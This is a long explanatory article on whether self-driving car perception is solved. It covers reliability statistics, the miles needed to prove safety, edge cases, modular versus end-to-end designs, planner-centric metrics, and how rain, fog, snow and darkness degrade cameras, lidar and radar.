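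Each nine took Tesla between 20 months and two and a half years. In 2019 Shashua put the gap between driver assistance and driverless perception at three orders of magnitude, or three nines. At Tesla's pace, closing that gap would have taken five to seven and a half years, which would put success between 2024 and early 2027. The estimate is crude because the two men were not counting the same failures, but it suggests that the argument is compatible with perception being good enough about now.

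The assumption that every nine takes equal work may also be too optimistic. If a type of object that is ten times as rare needs ten times as much training data, each nine is harder than the last unless fleets, computers and methods for finding useful examples improve just as quickly. They have improved a great deal, which may be why the work felt constant to Karpathy.

Reliability percentages are also hard to interpret without a unit, such as frames or trips. Tech Brew (2026) quotes a remark that traditional carmakers have learned the figure is "closer to 99.997%". If that were the share of frames in which a detector found an important object, it would miss one every 28 miles. If it were the share of trips completed without a failure, Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California would produce about one and a half failures a day. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on what the failures are.

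Karpathy's case is mostly about self-driving as a whole. When he told Patel that it was "nowhere near done", he meant that robotaxis were few and unprofitable, that remote workers still helped them, and that most people still needed a driving licence. He also said that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's technology, and that self-driving had crossed a threshold where it felt real. Waymo also distinguishes a good demonstration from a driverless car. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company calls developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in criticising this approach, since it is Tesla's strategy.

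### How many miles would be enough

If no benchmark can demonstrate the last few nines, a company can try to demonstrate them by driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far it would have to drive in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is no worse than the human one, this chance must be at most 5% at the human rate, which gives

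m = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover those roughly 275 million miles, and would have to drive further if there were a single death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring the injury rate as precisely would take only about 125 million miles.

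When Kalra and Paddock wrote, such distances seemed out of reach. In her 2025 interview, Cummings said that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles to be compared with human drivers, and that this was years away. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answered "We Don't Know". Waymo's analysis of driving up to June 2026 covers more than 270 million miles. That is ample for comparing injury rates, where its advantage is large, but too little to measure a death rate precisely.

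The same formula applies to perception. Shashua's limit was one perception failure in ten million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a perception failure, which is 450 million miles at 15 mph. Someone would also have to check the recordings for failures that did not cause a crash.

A safety record from old software may not apply to new software, either. The Center for Auto Safety's November 2026 podcast *Autonomously Unsafe?* criticises Waymo's statistics for relying on outdated versions of its system. It also argues that nobody can verify an AI driver in advance, so companies in effect validate theirs on public roads. Engineers can partly address this for perception by running a new version on every mile the fleet has recorded and investigating each object that the old version found and the new one did not. This won't reveal objects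 that both versions missed, and it is of limited use if the new cars have different sensors.

Koopman does not think even enough miles would settle the matter. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay from his newsletter, argues that a lower overall rate of severe harm is only a starting point. He imagines a robotaxi hitting a child on a sled in a crosswalk because its makers had not trained it for such a rare case, and predicts that a picture of the scene would outweigh any statistical analysis. This is partly a forecast about public opinion and partly a disagreement about what safety requires, since someone who cares only about total injuries could accept that crash if the same cars had prevented many others.

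### Unfamiliar objects

A child on a sled is what the industry calls an edge case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because it had never trained on rain or roadworks, where people wear yellow coats and vests. On a million frames of dry streets, the system would have had an excellent average score despite this fault.

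He compares training data to lottery tickets. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably never see a grand prize and might conclude that there wasn't one. Rare situations are also a problem because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Ten million miles of training data would contain only about a tenth of the kinds, so the car would meet one it had never seen about every 1,100 miles. With ten times as much data, it would still meet a new kind about every 2,700 miles.

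Many edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Koopman asks how a car would interpret a student wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign. A detector trained on thousands of pedestrians and thousands of stop signs might still report only the sign. Vassilev and colleagues agree that people cope with unfamiliar road conditions far better than AI models do, and call this an open research problem. They write that the only known remedy is to train on data for every possible condition, which nobody can collect. Companies also generate artificial data, but the researchers warn that it can worsen performance on real roads.

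Developers reply that occupancy estimation lets a car avoid objects it cannot recognise, since a mattress reflects lidar pulses whether or not the training data included mattresses. Tracking will show whether the object is moving. If the camera's network misses the object, the car can rely on lidar and radar instead. This reply is strong for large, solid objects, and these methods probably explain much of the difference between Waymo's record and the results of camera networks tested on their own.

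Occupancy detection works less well for objects that are thin, low or flat, such as a hanging cable or a plank with nails in it. It can also report obstacles that aren't there, since a cloud of steam may reflect enough light to look solid. And a car needs the right label to predict what an object will do next. If it mistakes a person in a yellow coat for a road sign, it will not drive into the space where they are standing, but it may pass close by at full speed because it predicts that a sign will stay still. Once the person moves, tracking will reveal the mistake, perhaps leaving less than a second to react.

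General-purpose AI models might narrow this gap, since they have learned from far more varied images than any fleet has recorded. Patel suggested to Karpathy that robust perception and some common sense now come "for free" with language and vision-language models. Karpathy replied that the models were still fallible and did not automatically generalise to new situations. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate", meaning they report things that aren't there.

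A car that cannot recognise everything should at least detect when its perception is uncertain, so that it can slow down or request help from a remote worker. Koopman calls this a "huge technical challenge", because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. If a detector classifies a person as a road sign with 95% confidence, the car will not request help. He also doubts that more training always corrects a known fault, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He thinks that handling enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

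His definition of an edge case makes part of this argument hard to test. It covers any mistake not caused by faulty equipment, so every new incident counts as support. He also relies on news reports to judge that robotaxis are not yet good enough, and these show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Waymo's low injury rate is strong evidence that its cars handle most unfamiliar objects safely on the roads where they now drive, but weaker evidence about new cities and weather, where they will meet more things that are missing from their training data.

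## The case that perception cannot be separated from driving decisions

Some researchers and companies argue that perception can't be separated from driving decisions, because what a car needs to know about a scene depends on what the car is about to do. They reject the assumption, usually shared by people who call perception solved and people who call it unreliable, that perception is a distinct task with right answers. In their view, asking whether perception is solved presumes a boundary that good driving systems don't have.

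An accurate label can leave out information that a driving decision depends on. A detector might correctly report a person beside a van at dusk as "pedestrian, stationary, 30 metres ahead", but that doesn't help the car judge whether the person is about to step out. Some errors don't affect the car's driving, such as calling a parked bus a lorry, because the car would drive round either in the same way. How much an error matters often depends on the manoeuvre. Misplacing a parked car by half a metre may cause a collision if the self-driving car is squeezing past it, but not if it is turning off before it gets there.

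Apperceptive's *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who worked at the self-driving software company Perceptive Automata, traces the problem to how engineers train detectors. They collect images that people have labelled, train a network on most of them and test it on the rest. This works for questions with a clear answer, such as whether an image contains a bus. But two good drivers may disagree about whether a pedestrian looks impatient, which makes it hard to define an accurate label. The essay proposes asking whether a label helps the car behave well, and says Perceptive Automata had to build its own tools to measure this.

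The argument is weaker for judgements that engineers can check, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step out, than for those nobody can check, such as whether the pedestrian is impatient. Engineers can take all the pedestrians that a system gave a 30% chance of stepping out and see whether 30% of them did.

### What a box leaves out

In a modular design, engineers build separate software for perception, prediction and planning, and decide what each part passes to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that an object detector typically outputs only a bounding box and a class label. With tracking added, the planner might receive data showing a stationary pedestrian 30 metres ahead and three metres to the right. The camera may also have recorded that the person was looking at the vehicle or had one foot over the kerb, but the interface doesn't pass that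 information to the planner.

The interface between perception and planning can also discard uncertainty. Suppose a detector is 40% confident that someone is in the lane but only reports detections above 50%. The planner then treats the lane as empty, although a sensible driver would slow down for a 40% chance of a person. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) called this interface "very ill-defined" and said that carrying uncertainty through a whole modular system was very hard. He also showed a Tesla using the oncoming side of a clear road to avoid a puddle. That example is mostly about planning, since even if a detector reported the puddle perfectly, an engineer would still have to specify how much risk to take to avoid it.

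Engineers could add fields for gaze, confidence and puddle depth, but Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving, because much of what matters is "very hard to engineer". In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that perception teams may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. For example, a team could raise its average precision by detecting more parked cars in the distance without making the car drive any better.

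### Learned object vectors

One remedy is to keep the list of objects but let training determine how to describe them. Waymo researchers tested this in *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Their software first sorts lidar points into three groups: road users that an ordinary detector has found, ten-metre squares of ground, and clusters of the remaining points, which include objects that fit none of the detector's labels. It then matches the points to camera pixels and retrieves the information that a network trained on a large collection of images has extracted from those pixels. Finally, it combines that information with the shape and recent positions of each object or patch of ground to produce a vector, which is a list of numbers.

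A few hundred of these vectors describe the scene. They go to a prediction network along with the usual boxes, road map and traffic-light states. Training adjusts the vectors to make the predicted paths more accurate.

The prediction network produced six possible paths for each road user over the next eight seconds. Adding the vectors reduced the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six from 58 to 52 centimetres. A second score, which rewards assigning a high probability to the right path, improved by 6.6% overall and by 12.4% on about 4,000 difficult scenes. The vectors also protected against missed detections. When the researchers deleted half the road users' boxes at random, the system with vectors still scored about as well as the system without them using every box.

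Gaze, the most common example of what boxes omit, probably explains little of this improvement. Removing the vectors for leftover objects eliminated almost all of the gain in the second score, while removing those for road users eliminated only about a quarter. Mu and colleagues suggest that a box is usually enough to describe how a road user moves. Gaze could still be decisive when someone is about to step out, but such scenes are too rare to affect an average much.

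### Training perception for the plan

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) went further with UniAD, a research system that trains perception, prediction and planning together. It converts images from several cameras into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. Separate stages track road users, map the lanes, forecast where the road users will go, and predict which parts of the road will be occupied.

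These stages communicate mostly through learned vectors called queries. One query represents the car itself, and each of the others represents one road user or road element. The planner combines the car's query with a command such as "turn left", reads the grid again and outputs a path. Because it reads the grid directly, it can use information that never became part of an object. A final step moves the path away from space that is forecast to be occupied. During training, errors in the plan also change the perception stages, so the tracker learns partly from how well the car would have driven.

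On recorded drives, UniAD's planned path collided with something in 0.43% of cases. The rate was 0.77% for a version trained to plan without any of the intermediate tasks, and 0.94% for one that shared features but gave each task a separate output. Joint training and making the network track, map and forecast explicitly both helped. UniAD was slightly worse at tracking than a specialist tracker, and Hu and colleagues describe cases in which it missed an object but still planned a reasonable path. The tests were not closed-loop, so other road users could not react to the plan.

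More recently, *UniTeD* (2026) also found that a system drives better in simulation when perception and planning are trained jointly rather than separately. But end-to-end training does not necessarily remove the boundary between the two. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most end-to-end research systems still compress the scene into a summary and pass it to a separate planner, which cannot go back to the sensor data for missing details.

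Companies also use the term "end-to-end" loosely. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, says the term describes how engineers train a network, which may still have separate components. Waymo trains its driving network this way. The network's perception component passes on both learned vectors and a readable list of objects and road features.

Tesla describes a more unified design. Elluswamy said that a single network takes in the camera video, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. Thirty seconds of input can amount to two billion tokens, the small pieces of data the network processes, while the output is about two tokens. There is no interface between perception and planning for engineers to design. The network no longer has to list vehicles or road boundaries to drive, though engineers can train it to do so as an extra task.

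Wayve, a British company that supplies self-driving software to carmakers, takes a similar approach. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepted a description of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a "gigantic neural net in the middle", but called this a simplification because the design also has to be safe if something fails. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram and suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down how modular their systems are.

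A network with no boundary between perception and driving decisions still has to perceive. If it processes a street in exactly the same way whether or not a person is in the lane, it will drive the same way in both cases. Engineers can test for this by deleting the person from a simulated scene and checking whether the car's path changes.

### Scoring an error by how much it changes the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a similar comparison to score ordinary detectors. They run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the objects the detector reported, and measure how much the plan changes. They call the result the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

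PKL(A) = Σ D(p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | objects reported by A))

Here A is the detector, x is the car's position at a future moment, and p is the probability the planner gives to each position. The sum runs over the moments in the next few seconds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

If the detector is perfect, the two plans are identical and the score is zero. Larger scores are worse.

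The person from the van has stepped out, and at a single future moment the car has either stopped before reaching them or driven on. Given the true objects, the planner assigns stopping a 90% probability. If the detector misses the person, the planner assigns stopping only 10%. The score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. The table compares this error with two others, and all the probabilities are invented.

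| Detector's error | Chance of stopping with true objects | Chance of stopping with reported objects | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the person stepping out | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |
| Finds the person but misses a parked car across the road | 90% | 88% | 0.002 |
| Reports a person in an empty road | 5% | 90% | 1.99 |

The first two errors are each one missed object, but their scores differ by a factor of almost 900. In the last row, braking for a nonexistent person scores worse than driving into a real one. This is a weakness of the formula, which measures how much the plan changed but does not account for how much harm the change would do.

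The planner in the 2020 paper was a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded paths. The researchers used it to score one of the best detectors of the time. The detector scored worst when it made a false detection directly in front of the car, which made a truck ahead appear to be reversing. It scored best at a moment when it reported several people who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and the plan didn't change. The researchers acknowledge that a taxi would need to detect people on the pavement accurately, since it has to find its passengers.

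They also showed members of the public 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the standard nuScenes score, and asked which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in each. Of 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL. This is modest evidence, since some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and what the public considers dangerous may not match what causes crashes.

The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another measure of this kind, warns that the same detections can score differently with a different planner, so engineers should compare only scores from the same planner. They also need to verify the planner first, because if it ignores cyclists, a detector can miss every cyclist without penalty. People who think perception cannot be separated from driving decisions would expect this dependence, since in their view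 the quality of a car's perception depends partly on how the rest of the car uses it.

PKL still keeps perception and planning separate, however. The planner in the 2020 paper received only a map and the outlines of objects, so a detector that also reported gaze would have scored no better. A company with an entirely modular car could use PKL to decide which detection errors to fix first.

### The black-box objection

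The main objection to merging perception with driving decisions is that engineers can no longer check perception separately for faults. Understanding AI explains that if engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether Waymo's perceptual component reported all of them. This check covers every pedestrian the car passes, whereas a test of the car's driving may reveal a missed pedestrian only when the error affects the car's path. Dolgov says a single-network design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for safe full autonomy at scale.

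Although the former Perceptive Automata scientist argues in the essay for judging labels by their usefulness, the scientist is also cautious about end-to-end learning. The scientist calls it promising but argues that if engineers don't know which questions the network should answer about a scene, they can't be confident that it has the information it needs.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an independent validation layer on board that checks every path the driving network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. It also uses AI, so it is not just a set of readable rules. According to Waymo's December 2025 account, the readable list of objects makes this kind of checking possible while the car is driving.

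A validation layer of this kind is well suited to catching bad plans but may not catch perception errors. If it relies on the same list of objects as the planner, and a pedestrian is missing from that list, it will approve a path straight through the pedestrian. Waymo describes the layer as separate but does not specify whether it detects objects independently. Axios points out that insisting on such safeguards also raises the standard newer rivals must meet.

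Kendall accepts that it was reasonable to call end-to-end networks uninterpretable five or ten years ago, but says engineers now have good tools for understanding them. He considers it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code. He also thinks that combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds". He is right that modular cars are not transparent either, because no line of code explains why a neural detector missed someone in a yellow coat. But with a modular design, engineers can at least tell that the detector failed.

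Tesla replies that a network can drive without a readable scene model and still produce one on request. Elluswamy said engineers can prompt the driving network to output the occupied space around the car, other objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, or to explain a decision in plain language. Tesla also replays old failures in a simulator. In one of these failures, the car had driven too close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind another car. In the replay, a newer network moved aside much earlier. This shows that the driving improved, but not whether the newer network detected the pedestrian sooner or gave them more room.

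The readable outputs also show only what information the network contains, and that information may not have affected the path it chose. A network could correctly mark a car as stopped in its lane and still drive into it. Elluswamy himself described everything except the control actions as auxiliary.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception fixed and replaced its learned planner with 16 hand-written ones. These received UniAD's readable outputs, including detected objects, forecasts and an estimate of where the road was. In one closed-loop test in simulation, a car was standing 20 metres ahead. UniAD's own planner hit it after four seconds, while the best hand-written planner used the same detections to steer round it.

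Across 436 simulated scenarios, the best hand-written planner raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. This counts against the argument that readable interfaces discard too much, because a planner restricted to such an interface beat one trained to use the network's internal features. But the evidence is limited to one perception system from 2023. Seven of the 16 hand-written planners scored worse than UniAD's, and a newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

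The experiment also shows how a boundary between perception and planning helps to diagnose crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could have been at fault. Rerunning the planners with the simulator's true objects would help to separate the two.

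## How rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness affect what the car detects

Bad weather degrades sensor readings before software interprets them, so a detector may miss objects that it finds easily on a clear day. Bad weather also hides lane markings and makes roads slippery. These problems need different solutions, since a better sensor might detect a pedestrian in fog but will not help a car stop on ice.

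### What weather does to each sensor

A camera pixel counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the signal is about √N times the noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons from a sunlit coat has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. At night it might collect 25 photons from the coat and have a ratio of 5. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs nearby objects, because a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 42 centimetres in 30 milliseconds.

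Glare also removes detail from camera images. Each pixel can store only a limited charge, and once a low sun or an oncoming headlight fills it, the pixel records plain white. Some light also scatters inside the lens and reduces the contrast of objects near the source. Combining a short exposure with a long one recovers some detail, although objects may move between the two.

A raindrop on the lens bends the light and blurs part of the image, while mud or snow blocks part of it. Falling rain changes from frame to frame, but a drop on the lens may stay for several seconds and cause runs of missed detections that are too long for a tracker to fill.

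Fog weakens lidar on the way out and again on the way back. The fraction of light that survives the round trip to an object at distance R is

exp(−2αR)

where α measures how quickly fog removes light from the beam. Its value depends on how visibility is defined. Meteorologists often use the distance over which fog reduces a beam of visible light to 5% of its original strength. If that distance is 100 metres, then exp(−100α) = 0.05, so α is about 0.03 per metre. An object 50 metres away returns exp(−3), or 5%, of the light it would return in clear air. At 100 metres the figure is exp(−6), or 0.25%. An older definition, based on 2% contrast, would give 2% and 0.04%. The calculation assumes that fog weakens the laser's infrared light about as much as visible light, which is roughly true because fog droplets are larger than either wavelength.

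Lidar reflections also weaken with distance in clear air, roughly as 1/R² for an object that fills the beam. A lidar that can only just detect a dark car 200 metres away on a clear day would have a limit of about 48 metres in this fog. A laser ten times as powerful would extend that only to about 72 metres. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* that safety constraints limit how much energy such sensors may emit.

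A camera has an advantage in daytime fog because light from the object crosses the fog only once. A dark car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. At night the camera depends on headlights, whose light crosses the fog twice, and the fog also reflects some of that light into the lens.

Fog and snow also reflect laser pulses, which creates points where there is no solid object. Pandharipande and colleagues show lidar recordings in which snowflakes produce dense clouds of false points. Software can delete isolated points, but a distant pedestrian may also produce only a few. Standing water acts like a mirror and reflects the pulse away from the car, so the lidar may record nothing from the road surface.

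Fog affects radar much less. Radar waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and pass through fog almost unaffected. Large raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so a downpour weakens radar somewhat.

The long wavelength also makes it harder for radar to tell apart objects that are close together. A radar can separate two objects by direction only if the angle between them is at least about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the antenna. For an antenna ten centimetres wide, this is 2.2 degrees, or about two metres at a distance of 50 metres. A person standing beside a van would merge with it unless the radar could separate them by distance or speed. Radar waves can also bounce off a guard rail before reaching a car, which makes the radar detect a second car that does not exist. A newer type, imaging radar, measures height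 as well as distance, direction and speed, which helps to distinguish a bridge over the road from a lorry stopped on the road.

### Artificial rain and simulated fog

On a closed road in Virginia, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the ten camera networks could detect the red car and the dummy pedestrian in artificial rain, which was sprayed over the track by towers ten metres apart. The paper's main text gives the rate as 64 millimetres an hour, but its supplement gives 20 and 40. All three rates are heavy rain.

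The table shows the average reliable detection distance, in metres, for the five networks that draw boxes around objects. The ranges in brackets run from the worst network to the best.

| Condition | Car | Dummy pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80 (60–105) | 22 (14–27) |
| Rain in daylight | 61 (43–87) | 19 (8–35) |
| Rain at night | 23 (4–37) | 12 (5–24) |
| Rain at night under streetlights | 29 (5–37) | 7 (3–14) |

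In daylight, rain shortened the networks' detection distance for the car by about a quarter. Darkness then cut the remaining distance by more than half. The researchers did not test on a dry night, so the results do not show how much darkness would shorten the distance without rain. Streetlights helped the networks detect the car but not the pedestrian.

Deformable DETR detected the car from farther away than any other network in clear daylight, at 105 metres, but had the shortest detection distance on a rainy night, at less than four metres. An engineer who compared the networks only on dry days would therefore have chosen the one that performed worst on a rainy night.

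The pedestrian results are less certain. The best distance was longer in daytime rain than in clear daylight, probably because the sample was small. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the water, which made it easier to see in pilot tests. The researchers kept the poncho on in dry runs to keep the comparison fair, but a person in an ordinary dark coat might be harder to detect in every condition.

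These tests put real water between a camera and its target. Simulation allows many more combinations of weather conditions, but its results depend on how realistically the simulator renders rain and fog. Vassilev and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to drive a car towards a stop sign at 30 mph. They gave cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction three settings each, and combined these with four levels of obstruction in front of the sign, which made 972 scenarios. They then ran another 1,056, many of them more severe. They used five camera networks to detect the sign, and the networks' average confidence had to reach 0.75 while the car was still at least 25.55 metres away, the distance it needed to stop comfortably on a dry road.

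Fog and a low sun reduced performance most, but in the cases the researchers describe in detail, obstruction often mattered more than weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign on a clear day, the networks did not reach the required confidence until the car was 13.55 metres away. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, they reached it at about 12.55 metres, only a metre closer.

The rainy night made the networks less stable. Their average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 three metres further on. A car that began braking at the first reading might have released the brakes at the second.

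The study's evidence on glare is weaker. In its main glare case, the sun was ten degrees below the horizon, where it could not shine into a real camera. The researchers also altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture to confuse the networks. Average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, the same as for the altered sign under a high sun.

CARLA also simplifies weather and does not reproduce a real camera's motion blur. It sets fog density as a percentage, not as visibility in metres, so an engineer cannot easily turn these results into a limit for a real car. The team made two drives in a real vehicle, but these tested a sign partly hidden by a person, not bad weather.

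### Real fog and snow

Researchers have long had trouble collecting enough recordings of real bad weather. For *Seeing Through Fog* (2020), Mario Bijelic and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe and still found extreme weather too rare to train on, so they trained their fusion network on clear-weather recordings and tested it on the bad-weather ones. Others have distorted existing recordings instead. In 2023 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied 27 kinds of distortion, including simulated rain, snow and fog, to nuScenes and two other datasets. Systems that combined cameras with lidar were more robust, while camera-only systems were extremely vulnerable to distorted images.

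More recent work uses K-Radar, a dataset recorded with cameras, lidar and imaging radar in seven kinds of real weather. Two studies from July 2026 tested the same lidar-and-radar detector, L4DR, on it. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, trained it on all seven kinds of weather and then added a camera. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained it only on normal weather, rain and sleet, so fog and snow were new to it in the test. The scores below are average precision for detecting cars in a bird's-eye view, out of 100.

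| Weather | Lidar and radar, trained on all weather | The same with a camera added | Lidar and radar, trained without fog or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8 | 82.0 | 68.3 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 82.6 | 68.2 |
| Sleet | 59.3 | 63.0 | 56.0 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 93.9 | 81.3 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 88.5 | 74.8 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 60.4 | 31.7 |

The detector scored higher in fog than in normal weather, but the recordings come from different roads and traffic, and the foggy ones may have been easier. Comparing systems in the same weather is therefore safer than comparing one kind of weather with another.

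Lidar remained useful even in bad weather, and radar's ability to penetrate snow did not make up for its lack of detail. When Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, a system that combines a camera with radar, its overall score rose from 41.5 to 66.4 and its score in heavy snow from 40.4 to 49.1.

Adding a camera can make a car's perception worse. When snow, rain or fog covered the entire image, the detector L4DR scored 59.0 without the camera and 55.6 with an ordinary camera branch. An older detector, 3D-LRF, fell from 38.8 to as low as 25.4. The fusion network was using the obscured image as if it showed the road.

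Park and colleagues address this problem by estimating how reliable each pixel is. They label the training images as clean, partly covered or fully covered. The network compares the camera data at each point with the lidar and radar data there, and learns that they should agree in clean images but not in covered ones. From these comparisons, it learns to recognize unreliable patches of an image, and then reduces their influence by up to 80%. With this method, L4DR scored 59.0 on fully covered images, the same as without a camera, and kept most of the camera's benefit on other images. It processed only about four frames a second in the researchers' tests, and it does not yet estimate the reliability of lidar or radar.

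The last column of the table helps to separate the sensors' limits from gaps in the training data. L4DR scored 8.5 points lower in normal weather in Li and colleagues' test, so the two teams' set-ups evidently differed in other ways. Its scores in fog and light snow were lower by about the same amount or less, so leaving those conditions out of training seems to have had little effect. In heavy snow its score was 22 points lower, and missing training data may account for about 14 of those points.

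Recordings of light snow do not seem to be a good substitute for recordings of heavy snow. When Li and colleagues trained L4DR on normal weather and light snow, it scored only 30.6 in heavy snow. Simulated weather was not a full substitute for real weather. A version trained on normal weather and light simulated fog, snow and wet roads averaged 56.1 across the six kinds of real weather other than normal. The version trained on real rain and sleet averaged 65.4, although its training data included two of those six kinds. Both versions scored about 68 in normal weather.

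Li and colleagues also tried to repair the lidar data, using radar to estimate what the lidar would have recorded on a clear day. This raised the score from 81.3 to 88.8 in fog, but only from 31.7 to 35.9 in heavy snow. They explain that in the most extreme weather, too little structure remains in the lidar data to recover. More training data cannot restore reflections that never reached the sensor, although it can help software use faint signals.

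These K-Radar scores are for cars within 72 metres of the vehicle and no more than about six metres to either side of it. Pedestrians are smaller and reflect less of a radar's signal, so they are probably harder to detect in the same conditions.

### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Crash records could show whether these weaknesses matter on public roads. In the best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding compared 2,100 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes involving human-driven vehicles. Automated driving systems appeared less likely to crash than human drivers in most comparable situations. But the odds ratio was 5.25 at dawn or dusk and 1.98 for turns, which would mean that automated vehicles did relatively worse in those conditions.

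It is tempting to blame low sun and fading light, but an odds ratio of this kind compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven. Suppose 4% of human drivers' crashes happen at dawn or dusk, and 18% of automated vehicles' crashes do. The odds ratio is

(0.18/0.82) / (0.04/0.96) ≈ 5.3

A fleet that did 18% of its driving at those hours could produce this result even if it were equally safe all day. Matching crashes by their circumstances does not remove the problem unless it also accounts for when each fleet drives. Companies must also report minor contacts that a human driver might never report to the police. A crash record may not show whether the automated vehicle failed to detect something.

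Newer data contradicts the result for turns, at least for Waymo. Waymo's 2025 study of crash types did account for distance, and it found some of its largest improvements at intersections, where most turns take place. The study did not sort crashes by light, so it does not settle the result for dawn and dusk. Waymo's lidar does not need daylight, so there is less reason to expect a large weakness at dusk in its cars than in cars that rely on cameras.

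### Where driverless services stop

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions its cars already handled by October 2025, and snow as one the company was still preparing for. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and had practised losing traction on ice at closed tracks.

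Its sixth-generation cars use heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep their sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, and the car changes its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Each car also shares information about local conditions with the rest of the fleet.

Waymo gives no detection rates or crash figures for snow, and its 50,000 miles of winter tests are too few to establish safety from crashes alone. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 0.2 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. The tests suggest that Waymo has identified the main problems, but they are weaker evidence that it has solved them.

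Detailed maps can help when snow hides the lane markings. In its list of lessons from 200 million driverless miles, Waymo calls maps especially helpful in poor visibility. But a snowbank can narrow a road or bury a lane, and the car then has to detect that the map no longer matches the drivable road.

Rain and flooding have recently caused more visible trouble than snow. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the suspension to heavy rain and local flooding.

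Waymo paused service again on 23 November, before the bad weather arrived. It cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause is weak evidence that the cars' perception was worse than a human driver's.

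The flooded streets are harder to interpret. Cameras, lidar and radar may detect the surface of the water, but none of them directly measures its depth. Human drivers can't measure it directly either, so they look for clues, such as how much of a kerb is still showing or how far the water comes up the wheels of the car in front. Using those clues requires judgement as well as detection. A Waymo that stopped at the edge of a flood might have perceived the water correctly but had no safe route round it.

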